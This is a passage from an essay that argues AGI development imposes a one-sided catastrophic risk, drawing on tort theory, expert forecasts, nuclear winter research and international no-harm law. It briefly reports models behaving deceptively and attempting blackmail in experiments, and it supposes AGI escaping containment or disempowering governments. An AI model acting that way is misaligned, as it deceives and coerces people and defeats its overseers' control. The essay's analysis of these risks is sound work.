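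Advocates have a better argument in the history of nuclear regulation, which shows that a regulator can act without accident statistics. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, there was no method for quantifying the risk from American reactors until a 1975 study. Before then, regulators considered hypothetical severe accidents, worked out their consequences, and required several independent layers of protection. AI companies could adopt the same approach without agreeing on a probability of extinction. But reactor engineers could describe the accidents they were guarding against and put a containment building around the core. It is uncertain whether anyone could build an equivalent barrier around AGI, since the system might be able to look for a way through it.

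## Whether AGI risk is one-sided: the argument premise by premise

If nobody can build a reliable barrier around AGI, the danger reaches people who have nothing to do with building it. The argument that this is unfair has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Building AGI imposes a risk of catastrophe on everyone.
2. The people exposed to that risk impose nothing comparable in return.
3. A one-sided risk of this kind is permissible only if it works to each exposed person's advantage, or if those who impose it compensate the people they expose.
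4. Building AGI, as companies now go about it, does neither.
5. So building AGI in this way is impermissible.

The second premise applies Fletcher's distinction, and the third is close to Hansson's criterion. Fletcher's theory alone would not support the conclusion, because it calls for compensation rather than a ban. But the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

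### Whether building AGI endangers everyone

Someone can think human extinction from AI is unlikely and still accept the first premise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a tournament whose forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, that is about 1 in 2,400 a year, or four times HSE's limit for the public. To reject the premise, a sceptic would have to believe that the risk is far smaller than 3%, or that the evidence supports no estimate at all.

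Evidence from existing systems is mixed. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes that models have behaved deceptively when companies used them internally, and that some have attempted blackmail in artificial experiments. He adds that researchers dispute what those experiments mean.

Saeri and colleagues' own study seems to support a much higher figure, but its threshold for catastrophe is far lower than harm to everyone. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Earlier tournaments that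 used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The Delphi figures are good evidence that experts expect serious harm, but weak evidence about harm to everyone.

The first premise is safest as a claim about the leading companies as a group. A single company might accept that AGI is dangerous but deny that it adds to the danger, because its rivals would build AGI anyway. Suppose five people push a car over a cliff when four would have been enough. The car would still have gone over if any one of them had stayed out of it, but together they pushed it over. Likewise, if each of five AI companies adds no risk because the other four would go ahead anyway, their contributions add up to zero, even though the companies together create a risk. Whether the race excuses a company that joins it is a separate question.

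It is also doubtful that a single company adds nothing to the risk. The Delphi experts ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Weil writes that if one developer publishes information that helps others catch up, the leading companies may rush out new products carelessly. Weil thinks suing the first developer for the resulting harm would not be plausible, even though it had made that harm more likely.

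A company could also reduce the danger by getting ahead of careless rivals and then slowing down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months.

### Whether sharing the danger makes it reciprocal

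The most common reply to the second premise is that AI developers would die too. Their exposure is some evidence that they believe AGI can be built safely, but it doesn't make the risk reciprocal, because the other people exposed do nothing to endanger the developers. The same is true of the pilot whose house stands under the flight path.

A developer could instead argue that AGI risk satisfies the wording of Fletcher's equal-security principle. If AGI might kill everyone, a chief executive in San Francisco and a farmer in Peru have the same chance of dying from it, so they seem equally secure. But the principle entitles people to the greatest security that everyone can have, and both would be safer if nobody took the risk. Also, only the chief executive has waived any security by taking part in the dangerous activity.

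For harms short of extinction, even exposure is unequal. The Delphi experts rated how vulnerable various groups are, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median ratings for AI users and affected members of the public were 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically got 3 or 4, mainly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2.

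The ratings of who is responsible for addressing the risks showed the opposite pattern. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and other rule-makers did for most, while affected members of the public got 2 or 3. One expert wrote that the public lacks "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

These ratings fit the second premise, but they don't measure who imposes the risk. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of a group's obligation to act, its ability to act and its causal influence on the harm. Only causal influence resembles imposing a risk. A regulator could score highly because it can stop a danger that somebody else created.

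The study also points out that the people most vulnerable to a risk normally differ from those responsible for preventing it. In aviation, for example, the public is most vulnerable to failures, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear primary responsibility for preventing them. That comparison doesn't help the developers much, since falling aircraft parts are one of Fletcher's clearest cases of nonreciprocal risk. The study notes that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to make those responsible for aviation safety answerable to the public. For AI, such mechanisms are new or don't exist.

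### Users and investors

The second reply is that many of the exposed people take part, because they use AI or invest in it. A subscriber who pays $240 a year to a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, roughly Anthropic's current rate, supplies about one part in 170 million. That sounds negligible, but a tiny share of an enormous risk may not be. If the company accounts for an expected 164,000 deaths a year, as in the earlier calculation for a 0.1% chance of extinction, the subscriber's share would be

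164,000 ÷ 170,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or one death every thousand years, compared with one every 7,600 years for an average American driver.

Dividing the risk according to money is crude, because part of the subscription pays for running the current model. Still, the figure suggests that paying users are at least partly involved.

It means that subscribers endanger one another about equally, and so have no complaint against each other under Fletcher's principle. The risk between users and companies is still not reciprocal, because the company's contribution is about 170 million times the subscriber's. The billions of people who don't use AI could have a small complaint against those who pay for it. None of these nonusers imposes a comparable risk on the companies.

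Investors vary more. Someone who supplies billions of dollars and expects a share of the profits has a role much like the developers', while a pensioner whose fund holds a few shares is more like a subscriber.

### Rival companies and rival states

The third reply is correct, but only about the risks that the leading developers impose on one another. These risks are roughly the same in degree and kind, so under Fletcher's principle none of the developers has a claim against the others. An exception would be a company that took much less care than its rivals, as a negligent driver does. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that such a company could also weaken the others' incentives to be careful.

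But this reciprocity covers only the developers. If two lorry drivers race each other through a village, the villagers can complain about both of them, even though the drivers can't complain about each other.

The same is true of states. If the United States and China both promote AGI, they may impose similar risks on each other. Bostrom imagines the two nearly level in the race and agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres are idle. Both could gain from this even if neither had a complaint against the other, just as the mill owners could all gain from lining their reservoirs.

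Treating each state as a single party also ignores differences among the people inside it. An American who opposes AGI development doesn't impose a risk on China merely by living in the same country as OpenAI, though she may have voted for a government that supports AGI development. Countries with no leading developer fall outside this community of risk. The risk is reciprocal among the leading developers, and perhaps among the governments that back them, but widening the community to all of humanity would include billions of people who don't add to the risk.

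### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

An American court would face a version of this question under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which excludes activities "of common usage". Weil would treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In an online comment quoting his own paper, he says that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, because they need enormous computing resources. He admits that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation in the law.

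In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung thought that frontier AI "could conceivably qualify", because only a few firms develop it and the risks might be unusually large. They also warned that courts rarely add to the list of such activities. Ramakrishnan now argues that negligence is the better rule. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including some outside the United States, making it harder to call the activity abnormal. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the company's newest hacking capabilities within 18 months.

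This affects the legal test more than fairness. If the number of developers rose from five to five hundred, most of the world's eight billion people would still impose no comparable risk. The second premise would fail only if ordinary people began doing something equally dangerous. That could happen in an extreme case Bostrom mentions, in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could run on consumer hardware. The risk might then be reciprocal, but everyone would be in much greater danger.

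Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, even though much of the benefit goes to other people. A company might respond by stopping its chatbot from suggesting medical diagnoses, even if the suggestions would prevent more deaths than they caused. This is a serious argument about incentives, but it doesn't address a complaint about one-sided risk. In a footnote, Ramakrishnan says he mostly sets aside justice between the injurer and the victim. For dangers as large as a biological catastrophe, he thinks the total harm and benefit plausibly outweigh it. Weil's case for strict liability also rests mainly on incentives, so their disagreement does little to resolve whether the risk is fair.

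Weil and Ramakrishnan come closer to Fletcher's concerns when they discuss driving. Weil says that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained a dangerous AI system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that social norms permit the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of an AI system with a significant risk of causing unpredictable harm. A jury could therefore find the release itself negligent. In Fletcher's terms, releasing such a system, unlike driving, isn't part of the background risk that people accept from one another.

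### Whether a one-sided risk must benefit each person

The third premise is stricter than cost-benefit analysis, which allows a risk that is bad for some people if others gain enough. It is stricter because someone who imposes a risk and can't reply "You do the same to me" should at least be able to say what the person at risk gains from it.

The premise probably needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose a government can save a city from a flood only by diverting the water towards a village, where it might kill someone. Many people would allow this even though the villagers would gain nothing. AGI developers could claim the same exception if AGI were the only way to prevent a comparable disaster. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could help avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. But diplomacy, vaccines and less capable AI systems can also help against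 those dangers, so the case for an exception is much weaker than in the flood example.

Hansson's version of the premise applies to the whole system of risks rather than to each risk separately, which makes it easier to satisfy. A farmer in Peru might therefore have no complaint if Californians bore comparable risks for her sake. No such arrangement seems to exist for a danger as large as extinction, so most of the advantage to her would have to come from the benefits of AGI itself.

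### The case that existing people would gain

Bostrom argues that AGI could benefit existing people enormously. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day that development is delayed.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would rise to 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

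(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%.

That calculation compares only launching now with never launching. Bostrom's other models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, roughly enough to offset the harm from ordinary deaths during that year. If the risk started at 50%, people would wait about nine years. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

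The economist Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers economic growth instead. In an example described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI makes the economy grow extremely fast but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. Over 40 years, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

Jones assumes log preferences, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold increase in consumption.

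The result is very sensitive to that assumption. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk in this kind of model falls to 2% or less. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises again if AI also reduces mortality. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds growth that would happen without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. It is therefore easier to justify a large risk of death by the prospect of a much longer life than by that of much greater wealth.

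### Whether each person would gain

Both models mainly describe an average person, whereas the fourth premise is about each person exposed to the risk. Bostrom does consider some differences between people, arguing that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. If he is right, it would be a mistake to assume that AGI development mainly sacrifices the poor for the rich.

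But he doesn't examine who would receive the treatments. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or people directly involved in a successful launch, might benefit more than others, and leaves this outside the scope of his paper. Suppose our Peruvian farmer would have only a 1% chance of getting the treatments, and would otherwise live her remaining 40 years. Her life expectancy after a successful launch would be

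0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years

She would therefore gain on average as long as the risk of extinction was below about 25%. This result supports Bostrom, since even a slim chance of a very long life outweighs a substantial risk of death. But if she had no chance of getting the treatments and no other benefit, any risk of extinction would leave her worse off.

The result also depends on valuing her thousandth year of life as much as her next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, the optimal waits in his models get longer, but the results don't change radically. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a full judgement would have to include factors he leaves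 out.

Average life expectancy can also rise even if most people die. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch killed 90% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. If everyone had the same chance of surviving, each person's life expectancy, judged before the launch, would rise too. But if the survivors were bound to be people in a few rich countries, the launch plainly wouldn't benefit people elsewhere.

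### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient has all three of the roles that Hansson distinguishes, because she bears the risk, stands to benefit and decides whether to go ahead. AGI developers impose the risk on everyone, and most people have no part in the decision. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though by Bostrom's reasoning about age he should, at 58, favour an earlier launch than most younger people. His life expectancy might improve if AGI arrived soon, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to take that risk for him.

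Only the developers are in the heart patient's position. People who don't use AI may benefit from a new drug or a cheaper product, but they have no say in AI's development and no guaranteed share of the benefits. Hansson's method is meant to identify troubling combinations of roles like this one.

The fourth premise is therefore true at present if "advantage" means a benefit that people can count on. No institution assures the Peruvian farmer of treatment if AGI succeeds, and nobody pays her for her exposure to the danger. This leaves open whether a share of AI's profits could compensate people like her. Someone who counts hoped-for benefits can reject the premise, but must be optimistic that humanity will survive and that the benefits will reach the farmer.

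If the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to systems that carry a risk of catastrophe. Ramakrishnan similarly says that highly advanced medical diagnosticians would probably be worth building even if fully autonomous, generally capable agents were not. A company could stop building the agents and continue with the diagnosticians. It could also continue with the agents if it reduced the risk to ordinary background levels, or if the people exposed were assured a share of the benefits large enough to make the risk worth taking.

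## Nuclear winter and the countries outside the arms race

The farmer in Peru already lives with a danger much like this one. Peru has no nuclear weapons, but a war between the United States and Russia could cause a nuclear winter that would ruin her harvest even if no missile landed near her. Nuclear winter is a closer comparison for AGI than driving or industry, because a few rivals create the danger and it could reach almost everyone.

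### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how a nuclear explosion can cause a firestorm. Heat from the explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wave damages buildings and starts more fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge, and the heat of the resulting firestorm carries smoke upwards.

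The effect on the climate depends mainly on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the weather and its air mixes slowly, so soot that gets there can stay for years and spread around the world. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift the soot higher.

Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly, rainfall decreases and growing seasons shorten. Famine can reach a distant country because its own crops fail or because the countries that normally sell it grain keep the grain for themselves.

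The second danger was recognized earlier. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a report from the 1970s, warned that countries far from the fighting could suffer because so many people relied on imported food. Smoke became part of the discussion in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much forest fires would produce after a nuclear war. In 1983 Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, extended the analysis to burning cities. According to the National Academies, the study's main scenario was a war with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (5 billion tons of TNT), which produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke and lowered temperatures on the northern continents to about −23°C. A 1985 study by the US National Research Council found less extreme cooling, of 10°C to 20°C.

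Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled smaller nuclear wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

### Who would starve

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues published the best-known estimate of the famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled six wars and calculated how crops and fisheries would respond. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that the smallest, between India and Pakistan, would produce 5 million tonnes of soot and reduce the world's calorie production by 7% over the first five years. A larger war between them would produce 47 million tonnes and reduce calorie production by up to 50%. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 million tonnes, and calorie production would fall by 90% three to four years later.

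*Extinction of the human species* puts the resulting death toll at over 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion for one between the United States and Russia. Russia and the NATO countries together have about 1.1 billion people, so even if every one of them died, nearly 4 billion of the deaths from a war between the United States and Russia would be in other countries.

These totals depend on some severe assumptions. Xia's team assumed that international trade would stop completely, which is why France, a major food exporter, does relatively well in the milder scenarios. The team did allow for people wasting less food and eating crops now fed to livestock. Xia acknowledges that the study simplifies a complex food system.

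Distance from the war protects countries only partly. The National Academies expect the worst crop losses north of 30 degrees latitude, in regions such as the United States, Europe and China, and milder losses nearer the equator. But they cite trade studies in which the shortages spread to the Global South and do the most harm in countries with high poverty and hunger. The farmer in Peru might therefore lose less of her crop than a farmer in Germany and still find it harder to buy food.

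### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, challenged the earlier results in 2018. Toon's team had assumed that 100 bombs of roughly Hiroshima's size would fall on crowded cities with about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. Robock's team then assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and calculated that this would cool the world by about 1.25°C. Reisner's team simulated the fires, using the fuel in an American suburb. In the simulation, only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, less than a twentieth of Robock's figure, and the temperature change was indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

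The two sides mostly agree about the effects of soot once it is high in the atmosphere. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere in its own model, temperatures fell by up to 2°C. The two sides disagree about how much soot gets there, which depends on how much fuel a city contains and how fiercely it burns. An American suburb may be a poor model for a dense Asian city. Reisner's result is also for a war with 100 small bombs, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia.

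Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s university researchers have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in a more aggressive nuclear strategy, but he accepts that the university researchers weren't politically neutral either. A scientist's employer is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city produces.

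The National Academies didn't settle the dispute. Their committee proposed four scenarios for others to study, ranging from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling itself. It considered climate modelling relatively robust but found large gaps in knowledge about fires and how societies would respond. Severe famine in countries outside the war is a serious possibility, but nobody can yet say how likely it is.

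### Who threatens whom

The risk between the main nuclear powers is arguably reciprocal. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and could destroy each other. Under Fletcher's principle, neither government has a claim against the other merely because the other endangers it. The risks are much less equal between the United States and North Korea.

New Zealand, by contrast, has no nuclear weapons and doesn't rely on an ally's promise to use them. It imposes no comparable risk on Russia or the United States, so the risk they impose on it is nonreciprocal.

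Japan, South Korea, Australia and most NATO members fall in between. They have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend them with its own. Because they take part in deterrence, their complaint is weaker than New Zealand's. How much a country contributes to the danger also doesn't reliably predict how much it would suffer. Australia relies on American weapons, yet it escapes starvation even in Xia's severe scenarios.

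A country that started a nuclear war could starve too, an outcome some scientists call "self-assured destruction". Sagan argued in the 1980s that this made even a successful first strike dangerous to the attacker. The danger gives governments a reason for restraint, but it is only common exposure, like that of a pilot whose house is under the flight path.

The dispute over soot can't make the risk to New Zealand reciprocal either, because the country contributes nothing to the danger on any estimate. It does affect how serious New Zealand's complaint is. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that the chance of a war between the United States and Russia is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that it would kill five in eight people in neutral countries, roughly the worldwide share in Xia's worst case. Each person's yearly risk would be

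1/1,000 × 5/8 = 1/1,600

or about six times HSE's limit for the public. If the war would kill only 1 in 100 of them, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit.

### What the exposed countries have done

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to use international law. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion of July 1996 held that either would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But the Court could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. They all agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations.

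Nauru, a small Pacific state, had argued in a related case that the law of neutrality covers damage that crosses a border from a weapon used elsewhere. The Court's opinion confirmed that neutrality applies whatever weapons the warring states use, but didn't define what neutrality requires. It is therefore unclear whether a country starved by the smoke from someone else's war would have suffered a breach of its neutrality. The possible exception for self-defence also depends only on the survival of the state using the weapons, not on that of the countries its attack might starve.

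Ross writes that from 2010 many of these countries began to criticise deterrence directly and to emphasise the human consequences of nuclear war. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on those consequences in 2013 and 2014. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing or using them. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty binds only its members, so it doesn't directly reduce the danger they face.

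The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026. Members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and testing, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Under Fletcher's principle, the states that exploded the weapons should pay, but they were not at the conference.

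Some of the same countries also want better evidence. Ireland and New Zealand introduced a UN resolution in 2024 to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries, including China, voted for it, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel has 21 members and held a public consultation in April 2026. Its findings are due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

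The panel's deputy chair, Tomonaga, survived an atomic bombing. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes him as hoping to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". That claim goes beyond the present evidence. According to *Extinction of the human species*, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The panel will be more persuasive to governments that rely on nuclear weapons if it treats whether nuclear war would cause extinction as an open question.

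### Whether deterrence protects neutral countries

A defender of nuclear weapons could reply that neutral countries benefit from them too. If fear of retaliation has prevented another world war since 1945, it has spared New Zealand and Peru the harm such a war would have done. The risk would still be one-sided, but it might meet Hansson's criterion by working to the advantage of the people exposed.

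Whether it does depends on how much rarer deterrence makes war, and how much deadlier. Suppose a war between great powers without nuclear weapons would kill 1 in 1,000 people in neutral countries. If a nuclear war would kill five in eight, deterrence reduces their expected deaths only if it makes war more than

5/8 ÷ 1/1,000 = 625

times rarer. If great-power wars would otherwise happen every thirty years, deterrence would have to reduce them to fewer than one in about 19,000 years. Some eighty years without such a war can't establish that. But if a nuclear war would kill only 1 in 100 people in neutral countries, deterrence would only have to make war more than ten times rarer, which is much easier to believe. So the reply depends heavily on who is right about soot.

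The protection also can't be separated from the danger. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, observe that every nuclear-armed state's deterrence policy relies on being ready to use its weapons. The reply justifies, at most, the weapons that deterrence needs. A smaller arsenal, or one aimed away from cities, would probably put less soot into the stratosphere if used, and a neutral country could accept deterrence but object to anything beyond what deterrence needs.

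Members of the ban treaty reject even this limited claim. Their December declaration called deterrence a "fallacy", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They could be wrong, since a country can benefit from a policy it condemns. But a government that claims to endanger other people for their own good should at least give weight to their objections.

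### A country without frontier AI

Peru is exposed to the rivalry among AI developers much as New Zealand is exposed to the rivalry among nuclear powers, and it can respond in similar ways. In February 2026, the UN appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Minkara explains that the panel will assess the technology's risks and benefits every year. Like the panel on nuclear war, it can inform governments but can't make them stop.

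Nuclear powers deliberately prepare to destroy cities, whereas AI companies don't intend a catastrophe. That may make the companies less blameworthy, but it doesn't make the risk reciprocal, since the reservoir's owner didn't intend a flood either. People in Peru can benefit directly from using AI, while any benefit they get from deterrence is uncertain.

In other respects AI is worse for Peru than nuclear weapons are. A country can prepare for nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, for example, examines how New Zealand could feed itself without foreign trade. No food reserve would protect Peru from an AI system that had disempowered the world's governments. Nuclear powers can also keep their weapons for decades without using them, and hope to, whereas AI companies build their systems in order to use them.

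## The duty of states not to harm other states

The farmer in Peru has no vote in the United States or China, but her government has rights against the governments of both countries. Under the no-harm principle of international law, a state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The principle developed through disputes about smoke, mines and rivers, so applying it to AI means reasoning by analogy.

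### From a smelter to a pulp mill

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion, traces the principle to a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia. Fumes from the smelter damaged land in Washington State, and Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the dispute. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for the damage since 1932. In 1941 it considered future harm and held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes cause injury in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for making sure that the company complied.

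In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI because the rule isn't limited to environmental harm. But a government that hosts an AI company knows only about a possible danger, not an actual one like the minefield.

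Governments adopted a broader environmental rule at a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of their declaration recognises each state's right to exploit its own resources. It also makes each state responsible for ensuring that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas outside any state, such as the high seas. The declaration wasn't binding, but the Court accepted the duty as part of international law in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion.

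In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform Argentina and negotiate before going ahead. But Argentina did not prove that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, so the mill stayed open. The Court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could seriously harm another country.

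### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the principle into detailed rules in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The rules cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to another state "through their physical consequences". The activity must take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The two states needn't share a border, and harm to people, property or the environment counts.

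"Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be "serious" or "substantial". The Commission considers probability and severity together, so the definition expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. It also judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have known, so an activity can count as risky even if the people running it think it is safe. In one of its examples, a safe reservoir becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and the articles then apply to it.

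The state where the activity takes place must then do several things:

- **Authorisation:** it must require operators to get its permission, including for activities that have already begun.
- **Assessment:** it must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries.
- **Notification:** if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must tell the states likely to suffer it, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response.
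- **Consultation:** if any of these states asks, they must all look for preventive measures that strike an "equitable balance of interests".

To strike that balance, the states consider how large the risk is and whether anyone could prevent or repair the harm. They compare the activity's advantages for the host state with the potential harm to the others, and ask whether a safer activity could replace it. They also consider who will pay for prevention, and what standards the endangered state applies to similar activities at home. The Commission refused to give endangered states a veto, so if the states can't agree, the host state may go ahead as long as it takes the others' interests into account.

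The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, meaning the general practice that states accept as legally required. The UN General Assembly merely took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*).

### Due diligence

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of conduct. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it doesn't break the law merely because harm occurs. This standard, known as due diligence, resembles negligence more than strict liability. The standard rises with the danger, and the International Law Commission expects much more care over "ultra-hazardous" activities than over ordinary ones. The Commission also expects more from rich states than from poor ones, and places the greater burden of proof on the host state in disputes over whether it took enough care.

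A state can't excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own laws. During the American Civil War, a shipyard in neutral Britain built the Alabama, a warship that the Confederacy used against Northern shipping. In the later arbitration, Britain argued that it had owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend its failure to supervise an AI company by saying that its legislature had never given it the power.

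### What the climate opinion added

In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice extended this duty beyond direct cross-border harm, such as fumes from a single smelter. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only such harm. The court said that a risk can be significant because of the combined effect of many states' and companies' actions, even if it is hard to identify any one state's share. A host state therefore can't escape the duty just by arguing that AI companies elsewhere would create the same danger.

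The Court also explained how states can be responsible for what private companies do. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that international law attributes a non-state group's conduct to a state only if the state had "effective control" over the group, and that even financing and equipping it isn't enough. But under the climate opinion, a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies, whether or not it controlled them. The United States could therefore be responsible for failing to supervise OpenAI properly, though not for everything OpenAI does.

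The Court held that a state can break its obligations before any damage occurs. Proof that the breach caused damage is needed only when another state claims reparation. This is essential when the risk is an existential catastrophe, since nobody could bring a claim afterwards. The Court also agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

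These statements are not binding, and the Court was discussing the environment. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" partly because the risk was "indisputably established", a conclusion it based on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel. There is no comparable agreement about the risk from AGI, though the UN's new scientific panel on AI might help produce one.

### Applying the rules to a host state

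The United States hosts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the requirement of territory or control is easy to meet. If an American company trained a model in another country, both states might have duties.

The risk would also be significant on fairly low estimates. Even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss for Peru's population of roughly 34 million would be

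34,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 3,400 deaths a year

which is far worse than the harm from the Trail smelter. But the tribunal in that case had evidence of damage that had already happened, while the figure for AGI is only a judgment.

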